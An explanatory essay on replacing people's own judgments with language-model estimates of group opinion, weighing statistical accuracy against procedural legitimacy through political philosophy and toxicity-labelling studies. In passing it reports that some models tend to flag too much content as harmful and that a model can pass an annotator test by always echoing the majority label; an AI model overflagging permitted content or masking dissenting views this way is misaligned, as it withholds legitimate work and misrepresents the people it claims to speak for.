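# When AI Estimates of Group Opinion Replace People's Own Judgments: Statistical Accuracy and Procedural Legitimacy

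## Two standards for an AI system that answers on people's behalf

Companies, courts, pollsters and public bodies often need to know what a group of people thinks, and they ordinarily find out by asking its members. A cheaper way now is to describe the group to a large language model, an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce new text, and use the model's prediction of the group's answer. A model used this way is a stand-in, meaning an AI system whose output replaces a judgment that particular people would otherwise give. Stakeholders are the people whom a decision affects, or whose view it is supposed to reflect. In direct adjudication, the stakeholders themselves give the judgment that the decision uses.

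Two standards apply to an AI system that answers on people's behalf. One is statistical accuracy, which is how closely its output matches what the stakeholders think. The other is legitimacy, which concerns whether people who had no part in a decision have reason to accept it, and whether anyone may enforce it against them.

Suppose a social media platform removes jokes about a minority when that minority finds them abusive, and a user reports a new one. The platform can show the joke to five members of the minority or use a model to predict what the minority as a whole would think. Researchers have found that on some tasks of this kind, a model comes closer to the whole group's view than a handful of its members do, so the platform may have a good statistical reason not to ask the five people. They could still complain that the rule depends on their judgment and that nobody asked them.

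### Evidence, fixed input or decision

How much that complaint matters depends on how the platform uses the prediction. The platform might treat it as evidence about opinion, which a human moderator reads alongside the wording of the rule and may set aside. It might give the prediction a fixed weight, such as one vote alongside the votes of two moderators, so that it counts even when both think it is wrong. Or the prediction might be the decision, so that the platform removes the joke whenever the predicted score passes a threshold. A company can move from one use to another without noticing. If a moderator has thirty seconds per joke and follows the model every time, the prediction is in practice the decision, even if the company still calls it evidence.

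Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, drew similar distinctions for citizens' assemblies and other democratic processes that an organisation might consult about AI. Such a process can inform an authority that remains free to interpret the results as it likes. It can specify a decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it on terms settled beforehand. Or it can bind the authority. Ovadya and colleagues add that giving a process more power is risky when the process is poor, for instance when its participants are uninformed or do not represent the public. The same applies to a stand-in, since an error that does little harm in a briefing note may be intolerable in an automatic rule. But their scale measures how much power an organisation hands over to people, and a platform that uses a stand-in hands over none, because it picks the model, writes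 the instructions and can replace both.

### How far an estimate misses

An estimate here is a prediction of what a group or a person would judge, made without asking them. The average answer of five members of a minority is also an estimate, since nobody asked the rest. Three quantities describe how good an estimator is. Bias is the difference between its average estimate, over many repetitions, and the true value. Variance measures how much its estimates scatter around their average. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between its estimates and the true value, and it equals the squared bias plus the variance.

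Suppose people rate the joke from 0 (harmless) to 100 (plainly abusive), and the average over the whole minority is 60. Members' ratings have a variance of 900, which corresponds to a typical distance of 30 points from the average. The average rating of five members drawn at random is unbiased, because high and low draws cancel out in the long run. Its mean squared error therefore equals its variance, which is 900 divided by 5, or 180. This corresponds to a typical error of about 13 points.

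Suppose the model's answers average 68, with a bias of 8 and a variance of 16. Its mean squared error is then 64 plus 16, or 80, and a typical miss is about 9 points. That makes it more accurate than the average of eleven or fewer members, but less accurate than the average of twelve, whose mean squared error is 900 divided by 12, or 75. Asking more members keeps reducing this error, while averaging a thousand runs of the same model removes nearly all of the variance but leaves the 64 that comes from bias.

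The figures don't show differences within the minority. Suppose older members, half of the minority, rate the joke 80 on average and younger members rate it 40. The model's estimate of 68 is then 12 points off for the older half and 28 points off for the younger. Even a perfect estimate of the minority's average, 60, would be 20 points from the average of either half. Mean squared error measures distance from a target that somebody chose, in this case the minority's overall average.

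### Legitimacy as belief and as moral standing

People use the word legitimacy in two senses. The sociologist Max Weber used it descriptively. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), a regime is legitimate in his sense when the people under it believe that it is. Surveys and experiments can measure this perceived legitimacy. A decision has normative legitimacy when it deserves acceptance. That legitimacy is procedural when the decision deserves acceptance because of how people made it and who took part, whatever its content.

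Legitimacy in the normative sense differs from being right. The political philosopher John Rawls, whose work is the starting point for much of this debate, held that an institution can be legitimate and still unjust, because legitimacy is a less demanding standard than justice. Most theories in this field concern states, which can tax and imprison people who never agreed to their rule. The theories apply less strongly to a platform, which can delete posts but whose users can leave. They apply with nearly full force when a court or a ministry uses the stand-in.

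People may accept an AI system's authority even if that authority is not justified. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey by researchers at IE University in which 51 percent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 40 percent among Americans, 31 percent among Britons and above 75 percent among Chinese respondents. These figures measure acceptance of the idea in the abstract. They don't show whether the supporters are right, or what obligation the remaining Europeans would have to obey a law written by an AI system.

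Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a laboratory experiment on why people care about having a say. Participants, many of them students, did a tedious task for a fixed income and owed 30 percent of it as a tax, which went to recipients from a list of ten organisations. The recipient was drawn at random by default, but participants could pay a little to switch to a system in which their votes influenced the choice. They would pay more for systems that gave them more influence, and they paid the tax more faithfully under those systems. Most also believed, correctly, that the others would back recipients they themselves found acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted influence mainly as a means to the result they preferred. If that is general, an AI system that answers for people might win acceptance by delivering results they like, without giving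 them a say. But the default was a lottery, which insults no one, so we can learn little from the experiment about how people react when a company or an official takes away a say they thought was theirs.

### Good results, an equal say, or both

The instrumental view holds that only the quality of a procedure's decisions can justify it. In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, the philosopher Richard Arneson argues that where democracy is legitimate, it is because it has better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. One argument for the view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry, is that political power is power over others, so only their interests or rights can justify it. On this argument, any distribution of that power, even an equal one, must be justified by its results.

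The instrumental standard does not inherently favour machines, and a well-known instrumental argument for voting rests on the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, votes sincerely and judges independently of the others, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51 percent of the time, the chance is about 98 percent. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 99.97 percent, which is too high.) The weak point is the assumption of independence, because voters persuade one another and share blind spots. The problem is worse for ten thousand runs of one model, which share nearly all their blind spots.

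An instrumentalist has to accept whichever decision procedure produces the best results. Lechterman imagines an AI ruler that governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good, and supposes that engineers have overcome its biases and its vulnerability to hacking. A consistent instrumentalist would then have to believe that people are morally obligated to hand political decisions to it.

Pure proceduralists hold that only the procedure matters, and many base this view on people's equal status. People who share a society disagree about how to run it, and anyone who insists on one particular way is in effect claiming to be dictator, as the philosopher Peter Singer put it. Giving everyone an equal say is a fair compromise among such claims. The philosopher Thomas Christiano adds that people understand each other's interests poorly and with a bias toward their own, and that everyone has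 an interest in being able to see that others treat them as equals. This last point is a reason to object to the platform's model, because five raters can check that their ratings entered the average, but nobody can tell what part of a model's prediction, if any, came from them. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, also sees a practical stake, since no known state has authority over all its subjects on every issue, and democratic states may have fewer such gaps if a law's democratic origin can itself create a duty to obey.

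Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, objects that fairness alone cannot explain why people value democracy. A coin toss is also fair, since everyone has the same zero chance of changing the outcome, and it costs far less than an election. Hardly anyone would accept government by coin toss, so people must value something else in democracy. Estlund guesses that they expect voters' views to contain some intelligence.

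Proceduralists answer that only a vote treats people publicly as equals. That answer is incomplete for AI. As Arneson (2019) points out in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, Niko Kolodny, who defends democracy as part of a society without superiors and inferiors, allows that equality survives when nobody has any influence. Lechterman similarly notes that an AI ruler would not live among people as a privileged member of society, so objections to social hierarchy may not apply to it. He reports, with some sympathy, the view that people under such a ruler would lack the chance to see the social world as something they made themselves, but he is unsure how much that matters. The platform case is simpler because the company that chose the model does have influence.

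Estlund's own theory, epistemic proceduralism ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge), mixes the two views. It requires a procedure that does better than chance at reaching correct decisions and is the best at this among those every reasonable point of view could accept, though procedures outside that set may be more accurate. His model is the jury trial. A guilty verdict obliges the jailer to hold the prisoner even if the jury erred, and a vigilante who knows the truth still has no right to punish anyone. The verdict would lose this force if juries decided at random. The procedure therefore binds people partly because it tends to be accurate, even when a particular decision is wrong. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009) also applies the theory to people who never agreed to the procedure. If refusing consent would have been morally wrong, the refusal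 does not release them.

Estlund's most direct attack is on the step from accuracy to authority. In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound, he compared it to reasoning that because I am right about what the law should be, I should rule. He replied, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In his religious example, if knowledge gave a right to rule, adherents of the true faith could rule everybody who mistakenly doubts it, and he asked each reader to imagine being one of the doubters. His point rests on their reasonable doubt that these people are experts, not on the fact that they have not consented to be ruled by experts.

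Caplan was not persuaded, and replied in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities also boss people around, and do so without superior knowledge. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he found "Because I know best" a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected circular reasoning, in which a view counts as reasonable because many people hold it. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that a ruling majority is a boss like any other and needs a justification. He claimed only that superior knowledge does not provide one.

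Arneson has a better reply than Caplan's, because he gives up the idea that experts have a right to rule. In his example, five strangers must rope themselves together to get down a steep mountain. Three are experienced climbers, but the two novices demand an equal vote because the decisions affect all five equally. Arneson sides with the climbers, arguing that nobody has a moral right to take part in a decision when doing so makes it worse and imposes serious, avoidable harm on others. He reaches the same conclusion if the danger is only broken bones or a freezing night, or if the mountain is so tall that the descent takes the rest of their lives. But he doesn't think the climbers have a right to decide either. If experts would make better laws, but people would live better lives under democracy because voting makes them more public-spirited, then everyone should vote. On this account, experts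 and majorities can answer the question "what makes you boss?" only by pointing to the good that results from their rule.

Arneson admits that the mountain example proves nothing by itself. It persuades partly because all five people want to get down alive and because the climbers have a track record. Politics often lacks both a shared goal and a track record, and Arneson concedes that nobody knows how to build a neutral test for good judgment about justice. We can test a stand-in by comparing its answers with those of real people, but that measures how well it predicts opinion. Even if the platform's model predicted opinion perfectly, the platform would still need a reason why the minority's average opinion should decide whether the joke stays.

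Another reason for doubt comes from the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who argues that theories that prize accuracy treat citizens as suppliers of information rather than as people to whom a decision must be justified. A stand-in can supply the information, but it cannot receive a justification on anyone's behalf. This matters even more for deliberative theories, which hold that legitimacy depends on people exchanging reasons in public.

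### Whether there is an answer to estimate

Accuracy can only be a standard when there is a correct answer. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes three kinds of procedural justice, and the distinction depends on whether a correct outcome exists apart from the procedure.

In perfect procedural justice, such an outcome exists and some procedure is sure to reach it. For example, if several people want to divide a cake equally, they can have one person cut it and take the last piece. That person will cut equal slices to get as much as possible.

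In imperfect procedural justice, there is a correct outcome, but no procedure guarantees it. Rawls's example is a criminal trial. The court should convict the defendant if and only if they committed the offence, but even a court that carefully follows every rule will sometimes free the guilty or convict the innocent.

In pure procedural justice, there is no standard for a fair outcome apart from the procedure itself. If people voluntarily place a series of bets on terms that favour no one, and nobody cheats, the resulting distribution of money is fair, whatever it is. But Rawls adds that a fair procedure makes its outcome fair "only when it is actually carried out". Almost any distribution could have resulted from fair bets, so that possibility doesn't show that a distribution is fair. Even someone who correctly predicts that a gambler will lose his savings in a fair bet may not take them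 before the bet happens.

The platform's question can be of either sort, depending on what the platform has committed to do. If the platform is asking whether the minority, taken as a whole, finds the joke abusive, the answer does not depend on who finds it out. The five raters and the model are then two imperfect ways to measure the same thing, and mean squared error is a sensible way to choose between them. But if the platform has promised members of the minority that they will decide which jokes about them may stay, an outcome is right because they decided it, and there is no right answer for a model to estimate until they do. A model might forecast their vote very well, but even a perfect forecast would not count as their decision.

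Even when a question has a right answer, accuracy is not the only consideration. In Estlund's jury example, the defendant is guilty or innocent whatever the jurors think, but a conviction still requires a jury. People also disagree about which questions are purely procedural. Arneson accepts that some procedures are fair in themselves, such as giving two people an equal chance at a good that only one can have, but he denies that democracy is one of them.

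Much of that disagreement stems from pluralism. The term refers both to the fact that people who reason carefully and in good faith still disagree about values, and to the claim that decisions must respect this disagreement rather than average it away. Many pure proceduralists start from the fact and argue that where people share no standard for judging outcomes, only a fair procedure can make a decision legitimate. Rawls instead concludes that political power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Estlund applies a similar test to claims of expertise. He writes that even if the pope has a direct line to God's will, it does not follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

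These tests depend on what reasonable people could accept, but that is a weaker reason to use a model's predictions than it may seem. Rawls's principle concerns the basic rules of a society and idealised citizens, whereas a stand-in usually predicts what actual people would say about one particular item. Anyone who wants to replace a vote with a prediction would have to show that reasonable people could accept the replacement itself, and a low error rate does not show that. For example, the older and younger halves of the minority might both accept losing a vote on the joke. It is much less clear that either should accept a score of 60 as the minority's judgment, since that score describes neither half's view.

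### Four questions for each case

1. What does the stand-in estimate? It may be a group's average, the spread of views within the group, or one person's choice, and the decision may need something else.
2. Does a right answer exist apart from the procedure? If it does, a better estimate is a reason to use the stand-in. If the stakeholders' own act makes the answer, a better estimate is only a better forecast.
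3. How accurate is the stand-in, and for whom? The comparison should be with a realistic number of real people, and the error for each part of the group matters as well as the error for the whole.
4. Who can contest or overrule it? Stakeholders may be able to see the estimate, correct it or take the decision back, a power that theories of equal control treat as a condition of legitimacy, or only the organisation that runs the model may be able to.

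## Toxicity labels estimated by a model instead of given by the group

Online platforms train their filters on toxicity labels, which record whether a person finds a piece of text abusive. AI companies collect similar labels to check whether a chatbot's answers are safe. Groups can disagree about the same comment, so a company that wants to know what women or non-binary people think has to recruit them, which is slow and expensive when the group is small. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could estimate the group's answer instead. For women, one model estimate came about as close to the whole group's view as the pooled answers of three to five women did.

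### What counts as the right answer

For each comment and group, Amin and colleagues define the target as the average judgment the group's members would give if each answered for themselves. When people answer yes (1) or no (0), that average is the share of the group that finds the comment toxic. Observing it would require asking every member of the group.

A company can estimate what share of a group would call a comment toxic by asking a few members for their own views, which are direct labels. It can also ask people to guess the share, which is called perspective-taking, and it can ask a model the same question. A woman who guesses that 60 percent of women would object is estimating the same number as a model that outputs "60%", so researchers can score both against the same target. Her experience may help her guess well, but she doesn't have the other women's answers either.

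### Error when several answers are pooled

Suppose a company averages k answers from the same kind of source. Let b be the bias of those answers, V the variance of a single answer, and c the correlation between the errors of any two answers. The mean squared error of the average is then

b² + cV + (1 − c)V/k

Pooling more answers shrinks only the last term and leaves the squared bias unchanged. The middle term, cV, is the correlation floor. It comes from errors that the answers share, as when people who follow the same news overestimate the same thing. Averaging eventually removes all the scatter as more answers are added if c is 0, but a hundred answers are no better than one if c is 1.

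Direct labels from randomly chosen members are unbiased, and correlation between labels does not set a lower limit on the error of their average. If a share p of the group finds the comment toxic, one label has variance p(1 − p), and the average of k labels has mean squared error p(1 − p)/k.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 40 percent of a group finds a comment toxic, so k direct labels have an error of 0.24/k. A model with a bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01 has an error of 0.04 plus 0.01, or 0.05. This is lower than the error of four labels (0.06) but higher than the error of five (0.048). Dividing 0.24 by 0.05 gives 4.8, the break-even number of direct labels. Running the model many times can remove at most the 0.01, which would raise the break-even number to 6.

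That number depends on the comment as well as the model. If 95 percent of the group found the comment toxic, one person's label would have an error of 0.0475, which is lower than the same model's error.

Being more accurate than four labels is also a weak standard. An error of 0.05 means that estimates are typically off by about 22 percentage points, and two estimators with the same error can lead to very different decisions. Suppose a platform removes comments that more than half of the group finds toxic, so the comment in the example should stay up. A majority of five randomly chosen members would favour removing it about 32 percent of the time. If the model is biased upward, its estimates centre on 60 percent with a typical scatter of 10 points, and about 84 percent of them will exceed one half (assuming a bell-shaped scatter). The model would also tend to repeat the mistake on similar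 comments. A model biased downward would correctly keep this comment up, but would also keep up a comment that 60 percent of the group finds toxic, which should be removed.

### Where the bias comes from

Amin and colleagues divide bias into two parts. Representation bias comes from picturing the wrong mix of people, and processing bias comes from errors in turning that picture into a number. In their example, an older person guesses how members of Gen Z would judge the slang word "slay". They may rely too much on the few young people they know. Even with a typical young speaker in mind, they may hear violence in a word that the speaker means as praise.

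Either fault could explain why the model in the joke example answered 68 when the true average was 60. Older members of the minority rated the joke 80, and younger members rated it 40. The model would arrive at 68 if it treated older members as 70 percent of the minority instead of half, or if it had the mix right but added 8 points out of caution. Because the output is the same in both cases, the platform can't use it to decide whether to look for a model with better knowledge of the minority or to rewrite the instructions.

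Assuming the wrong mix of subcommunities causes more bias in a divided group. Amin and colleagues prove that the square of the representation bias is at most the variance between subcommunities multiplied by a measure of how wrong the assumed mix is. That measure is the squared gap between each subcommunity's assumed and true shares, divided by the true share and summed over all subcommunities. In the joke example, the variance is 400 and the measure is 0.16, so their product is 64, which equals the square of the 8-point bias. If older and younger members agreed, the wrong mix would cause no bias. The bound breaks down when an estimator gives weight to people who don't exist, which can happen when a model relies on a stereotype.

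The two parts can also reinforce each other. Two biases of −0.1 add up to −0.2, whose square is 0.04, twice the sum of their separate squares, while biases of +0.1 and −0.1 cancel. Amin and colleagues expect people's biases to reinforce each other when they judge a group they don't belong to. A man guessing how women see harassment may know too few of the women who are most sensitive to it, and may also apply his own higher threshold. In a model, they argue, the picture of the group depends mainly on its initial training on text, while the conversion into a number depends more on later training and the prompt, so the two errors are less likely to go in the same direction.

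Amin and colleagues have only indirect evidence for this separation. They compared models before and after the later training that teaches them to follow instructions. For Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, that training cut the variance from about 0.033 to 0.001 but raised the average bias from about 1 point to 10. This fits the theory, but they acknowledge that they cannot observe the two parts of bias separately. Overestimates on some comments can also cancel underestimates on others, so an average bias near zero doesn't mean that the estimates for individual comments are good.

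### The test on 120 comments

The comments came from *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2025). Half were aimed at women and half at men, with equal numbers of low, medium and high predicted toxicity. Duan and colleagues paid 546 crowdworkers in the United States to give their own views, and on average about 55 women and 54 men rated each comment. The share of each group that chose "toxic" or "very toxic" served as that group's true value. Other crowdworkers estimated these shares.

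Amin and colleagues added 97 non-binary participants, some of whom gave their own views while others estimated the group's. The researchers also put the perspective-taking question to models from the GPT, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families, using definitions and wording close to what people saw. In the main comparisons, the prompt did not include any of the ratings or a summary of them.

In all three gender groups, a single estimate from the GPT models tested had a lower error than a single direct label or a single human guess. Human perspective-takers tended to underestimate how many people would object. The models were less biased on average, and some overestimated the number. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) likewise reported that three models had a strong tendency to flag too much content as harmful.

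The figure of three to five labels comes from the comparison for women. A company might otherwise buy about that many, since *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) recommended five ratings per comment as the best balance of cost and accuracy. The finding applies only to models. When Duan and colleagues compared people's guesses with the same number of direct labels at the same price, the direct labels were always more accurate. Guesses did better only when members of the group cost much more to recruit than outsiders and the budget was small.

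Some features of the test favour the human panels over the model. The researchers simulated small panels by drawing direct labels from the same pool that defined the true value, so any chance skew in the pool counted against the model but not the panels. This matters little for women and men. If the true share is 40 percent, an average over 54 raters typically misses it by about 7 points. Non-binary participants supplied only about 15 direct labels per comment, which raises the typical error to about 13 points and makes the results for that group much less certain.

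Other features favour the model. Duan and colleagues published their ratings online in 2025, so newer models may have encountered them in training, and Amin and colleagues do not report checking for this. Amin and colleagues also found that pooling more human guesses soon stopped helping, which they interpreted as a sign of shared errors. But the panels would have stopped improving even if people's errors were independent, because only about eight women per comment had guessed what women would say, and the simulated panels of up to ten drew repeatedly from those eight.

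### Narrower and rarer groups

Amin and colleagues used *DICES Dataset* (2023) to see where models get worse. The dataset is a collection of chatbot conversations that many people of different ages, races and genders rated for safety. The part they used has more than 100 ratings per conversation. It contains no human guesses about what groups think, so it cannot show whether people would have guessed more accurately than the models.

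When the target group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black and Latino women, the error rose for all 16 models. The error was also generally higher for less common groups, such as Black raters compared with white raters. Part of the increase for narrower groups may come from measurement noise, because their averages are based on fewer raters. If only ten raters remained, and 40 percent of the group found a conversation unsafe, that noise alone would add 0.024 to the measured error. But for GPT-5.1, the only model whose errors the researchers broke down for this sequence of groups, most of the increase came from bias, which random noise would not explain.

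However, several models became more accurate as the target group narrowed from Gen Z to Gen Z men and then to Gen Z men with at most a high school education. A company therefore cannot infer a model's accuracy from a group's size or description, and has to check it for each group whose view it intends to use.

A model can also have a low error without distinguishing between groups. If it gives the same reasonable estimate for men and non-binary people, it will score well on comments where the two groups agree. Amin and colleagues therefore tested how well estimates tracked the difference between two groups from comment to comment. For men and non-binary people, the correlation between estimated and actual differences was 0.31 for people judging their own group, but between 0.05 and 0.08 for three of the larger reasoning models. GPT-5.1 did about as well as people when it used low or moderate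 reasoning effort. People's advantage over the three models is plausible but not firmly established, because the p-values were between 0.02 and 0.03 and 19 models were tested.

Neither people nor models were clearly better at tracking how women's and men's ratings differed. Neither tracked the differences between women's and non-binary people's ratings, and Amin and colleagues attribute this to the two groups largely agreeing. With 15 non-binary raters per comment, small real differences would also have been hard to detect.

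The researchers chose none of the 120 comments for attacking non-binary people. This matters because people judge attacks on their own group differently. Piot and Parapar (2026), in *From Self to Other*, measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Black raters agreed with other raters more about comments aimed at Black people (0.67) than about other comments (0.47). Women agreed with other raters less about comments aimed at women (0.37) than about other comments (0.53). Of three open models, only Llama 3.1 reproduced part of the pattern, for Black and gay raters. All three had only 8 to 14 billion parameters, so larger models may do better. Llama also matched real ratings better when asked to predict a group's view than when told to adopt an identity and answer for itself, which supports asking for a percentage as Amin and colleagues did.

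### Why reasoning often made the estimates worse

Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In the toxicity test, turning this on often increased the error, especially in estimates for non-binary people. One comment contained the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH", and 89 percent of non-binary raters found it toxic. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote that the comment attacked men and therefore did not target non-binary people, and it estimated that 42 percent of them would find it toxic.

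Amin and colleagues call this criterion drift. The model was asked how many people would object, but it reasoned about whether the comment met a definition. In their examples, this lowered the estimates. That improved accuracy for a smaller Qwen model, whose estimates had averaged 79 percent when the true average was 63 percent, but reduced it for the 32-billion-parameter version, whose average was already slightly too low at 61 percent.

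Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found a similar problem in a larger comparison. They asked models what share of raters would apply a label, such as hate speech, to a text. Some of the models had been trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. On texts that divided the raters, these models beat conventional ones in only 18 percent of matched comparisons. The researchers also read a sample of 40 answers in which two models diverged. In 85 percent of them, the reasoning model's answer focused on the written guideline as if everyone would apply it the same way, while the conventional model's answer took people's different backgrounds into account. Asking conventional models to reason step by step improved their estimates, so the problem may come from training on questions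 with one right answer rather than from reasoning itself.

The prompt also affects the estimates. Including definitions of toxicity generally made two of the GPT models more accurate, but adding three example comments with their true percentages made GPT-5.1 less accurate. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore change a group's estimated opinion without any member changing their mind, and only ratings from real members can show whether the new estimate is more accurate.

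### The checks still need people

Every accuracy figure in the toxicity test depends on labels that people gave directly. Without those labels, Amin and colleagues could have shown that their models gave consistent answers, but not that the answers were close to anyone's opinion. Slang changes, new insults appear and companies replace their models, so a good result on 120 comments supports using estimates only while someone keeps collecting new labels to compare them with.

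*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) shows why such checks are needed. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to estimate how offensive different age groups found a set of statements on average. The model alone was off by about 14 to more than 19 percentage points, depending on the prompt, and by more than 24 for people aged 50 and over. Adding a limited number of human ratings reduced the average error to between 4 and 6 points. On a politeness task, the better prompts were off by only about 7.5 points, and human ratings reduced that by about a point at most, but nobody could have known from the model's output which of the two tasks it was bad at.

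In its simplest form, their correction takes the model's average rating over all the texts and adds the average gap between human and model ratings on the texts that people also rated. This works for a question about many texts, such as how offensive older people find a forum overall. It helps much less when a platform must decide about one comment, because correcting the average can leave the error on that comment as large as before.

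*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) generalizes the break-even number. The method also starts from human answers to a set of past questions, and the model simulates respondents for each question. The first k simulated answers to a question give a confidence interval, a range that should usually contain the true value. As k grows, the interval narrows around the model's average, and if the model is biased, the interval starts to miss the human average. The largest k before misses become too common is roughly the number of people the model is worth. In one of the paper's illustrations, the true share is 40 percent and the model's is 60 percent, as in the made-up example above, and the interval misses the true share from about 18 simulated answers onward. The method carries over to a new question only if that question resembles the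 past ones.

Human checks also have to be independent of the model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that annotators who saw a model's suggestions strongly tended to adopt them. When the researchers used those labels to evaluate models, measured performance rose significantly. A company that asks staff to approve a model's estimates may therefore mistake their deference for evidence that the model is accurate.

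Regular checking can cost less than the original experiment. Suppose two randomly chosen members of a group label each comment in a sample without seeing the model's estimate. For each comment, the company subtracts each label from the estimate and multiplies the two differences. The average of these products estimates the model's mean squared error, because the two members' individual departures from the group average cancel out. With the figures from the made-up example, 1,000 comments and 2,000 labels would usually put the result within about 0.01 of the true error. A platform that handles millions of comments can easily afford this, but collecting the labels is much harder when the group's members are difficult to recruit, which is also when a company would most like to avoid asking them.

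Duan and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion about human guesses. On a small budget, their best estimates combined many cheap guesses from outsiders with one to three direct labels per comment. They said they did not advocate replacing direct labels.

### When a label sets a rule

Amin and colleagues concede that in "high-stakes or normative settings, direct stakeholder adjudication may outweigh purely statistical considerations", but they don't say what makes a setting normative. A researcher who uses the labels to estimate how much of a forum women would consider toxic is describing opinion, and can publish a better estimate if the first turns out to be wrong. When a company uses the same estimate to decide what people may post or what counts as harming them, the estimate does more than describe opinion.

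A model may estimate that 55 percent of women find a comment toxic, but somebody still has to decide whether 55 percent is enough to remove it. That decision also affects the person who wrote the comment, who may not belong to the group whose opinion counts. In ordinary moderation, though, women as a group lose little when a model replaces five hired raters, because they did not choose the raters or write the rule, and the raters' answers were only a small sample of their opinion. The loss is greater if the platform has told women that they will decide, or if a user appeals and is entitled to a judgment from people.

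Defining harm is harder to delegate to a model. In the toxicity test, the researchers chose the definitions, following earlier studies. They counted a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and somewhat likely to make someone leave a discussion. A model can estimate how many women would apply that label to a given comment, because that is a factual question. But women might change their minds about whether the definition is right after hearing one another's reasons, and a prediction of their first reactions would not include that change.

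Even routine labels can help define what counts as toxic. The written rules did not specify how much it matters that a hostile comment is aimed at somebody else, so non-binary raters settled this in practice when 89 percent of them called "MEN ARE TRASH" toxic. If the company had used only the reasoning model's estimate of 42 percent, its own reading of the rule would have replaced theirs, and nobody would have noticed a disagreement.

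Labels that train a chatbot's values have an even wider effect, because one set of them affects every later conversation and no user can appeal against a training example. If developers then use the new chatbot to estimate the next set of labels, the same bias can return, and agreement between the old and new models would be poor evidence that either is right. Amin and colleagues warn that estimates that vary little around a wrong average can entrench a single distorted picture of a group, and they recommend periodic human audits. For training data, it would make sense to let a model estimate most labels for large groups where it has passed recent checks, and to spend the savings on recruiting raters from small groups and asking people from every group what the definitions should be.

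## The alternative annotator test and the views it drops

A company that wants a model to label text in place of human annotators has to decide whether the model is good enough. Measuring its error against a group's true average, as in the toxicity test on 120 comments, takes dozens of labels per comment. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a check that needs fewer labels, with as few as three annotators and 50 to 100 labelled items. Roughly, a model passes if its labels match the annotators' labels about as well as the annotators' labels match each other. But a model can pass by giving the majority's label every time, and the minority's objections then disappear from the data.

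### How the test works

Suppose several people have labelled the same comments as abusive or not abusive, and the model has labelled them too. The test has five steps:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each comment, find the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the person set aside.
2. Find the percentage of comments on which the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and the percentage on which the person's share is at least as high as the model's. Ties count toward both.
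3. Subtract a margin from the person's percentage, because the model's labels are cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 10 points for crowdworkers, 15 for trained annotators and 20 for experts.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the model's percentage exceeds the person's reduced percentage by more than chance would explain. If it does, the model beats that person.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them, which means two out of three on the smallest panel.

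For numerical ratings, step 1 uses the distance from the remaining annotators' ratings instead of the share who agree.

The outcome depends heavily on the margin. Calderon and colleagues tested four models with different margins, and almost all of them failed on almost every dataset when the margin was below 5 points, while almost all passed when it was above 30. They accept any margin that the researcher can justify. The margin they suggest is largest for experts, whose labels cost the most, so a model may fall further short of a dermatologist than of a crowdworker and still count as a replacement. A smaller margin also requires more items. Fewer than 100 were enough in most cases with a margin of 20 points, but a margin of 10 points typically required 100 to 150.

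The researchers tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on ten datasets that ranged from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Results also varied within a dataset. Models passed when they judged the colours of a lesion but struggled with its shape. On replies to questions from queer teenagers, all of them did well at judging whether a reply was sensitive but failed on four of the other nine criteria. These models are now old, but the variation is a reason to run the test separately for each kind of judgment.

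### Two annotators agree and one dissents

Suppose a company hires three annotators, A, B and C, to label 100 comments about a minority group, and only C belongs to that group. All three agree on 70 comments. C finds the other 30 abusive, while A and B do not. The model gives all 100 comments the label that most of the annotators chose.

When A is set aside, B and C remain. On a disputed comment, the model and A each agree with B but not with C, so each has a share of one half. The model and A therefore tie on every comment, and the same is true of the model and B when B is set aside. When C is set aside, the model ties on 70 comments and wins the other 30, because on those 30 A and B agree with the model and not with C.

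Whether the model beats all three depends on the margin. With no margin, a tie is not a win, so the model beats only C and fails the test. With a margin of 10 points, the model's 100 percent exceeds the reduced 90 percent for A and B, and it beats everyone. (Strictly, the t-test cannot handle a case in which every comment is a tie, because its formula divides by the variation between comments. A single comment that broke the pattern would fix that without changing the result.)

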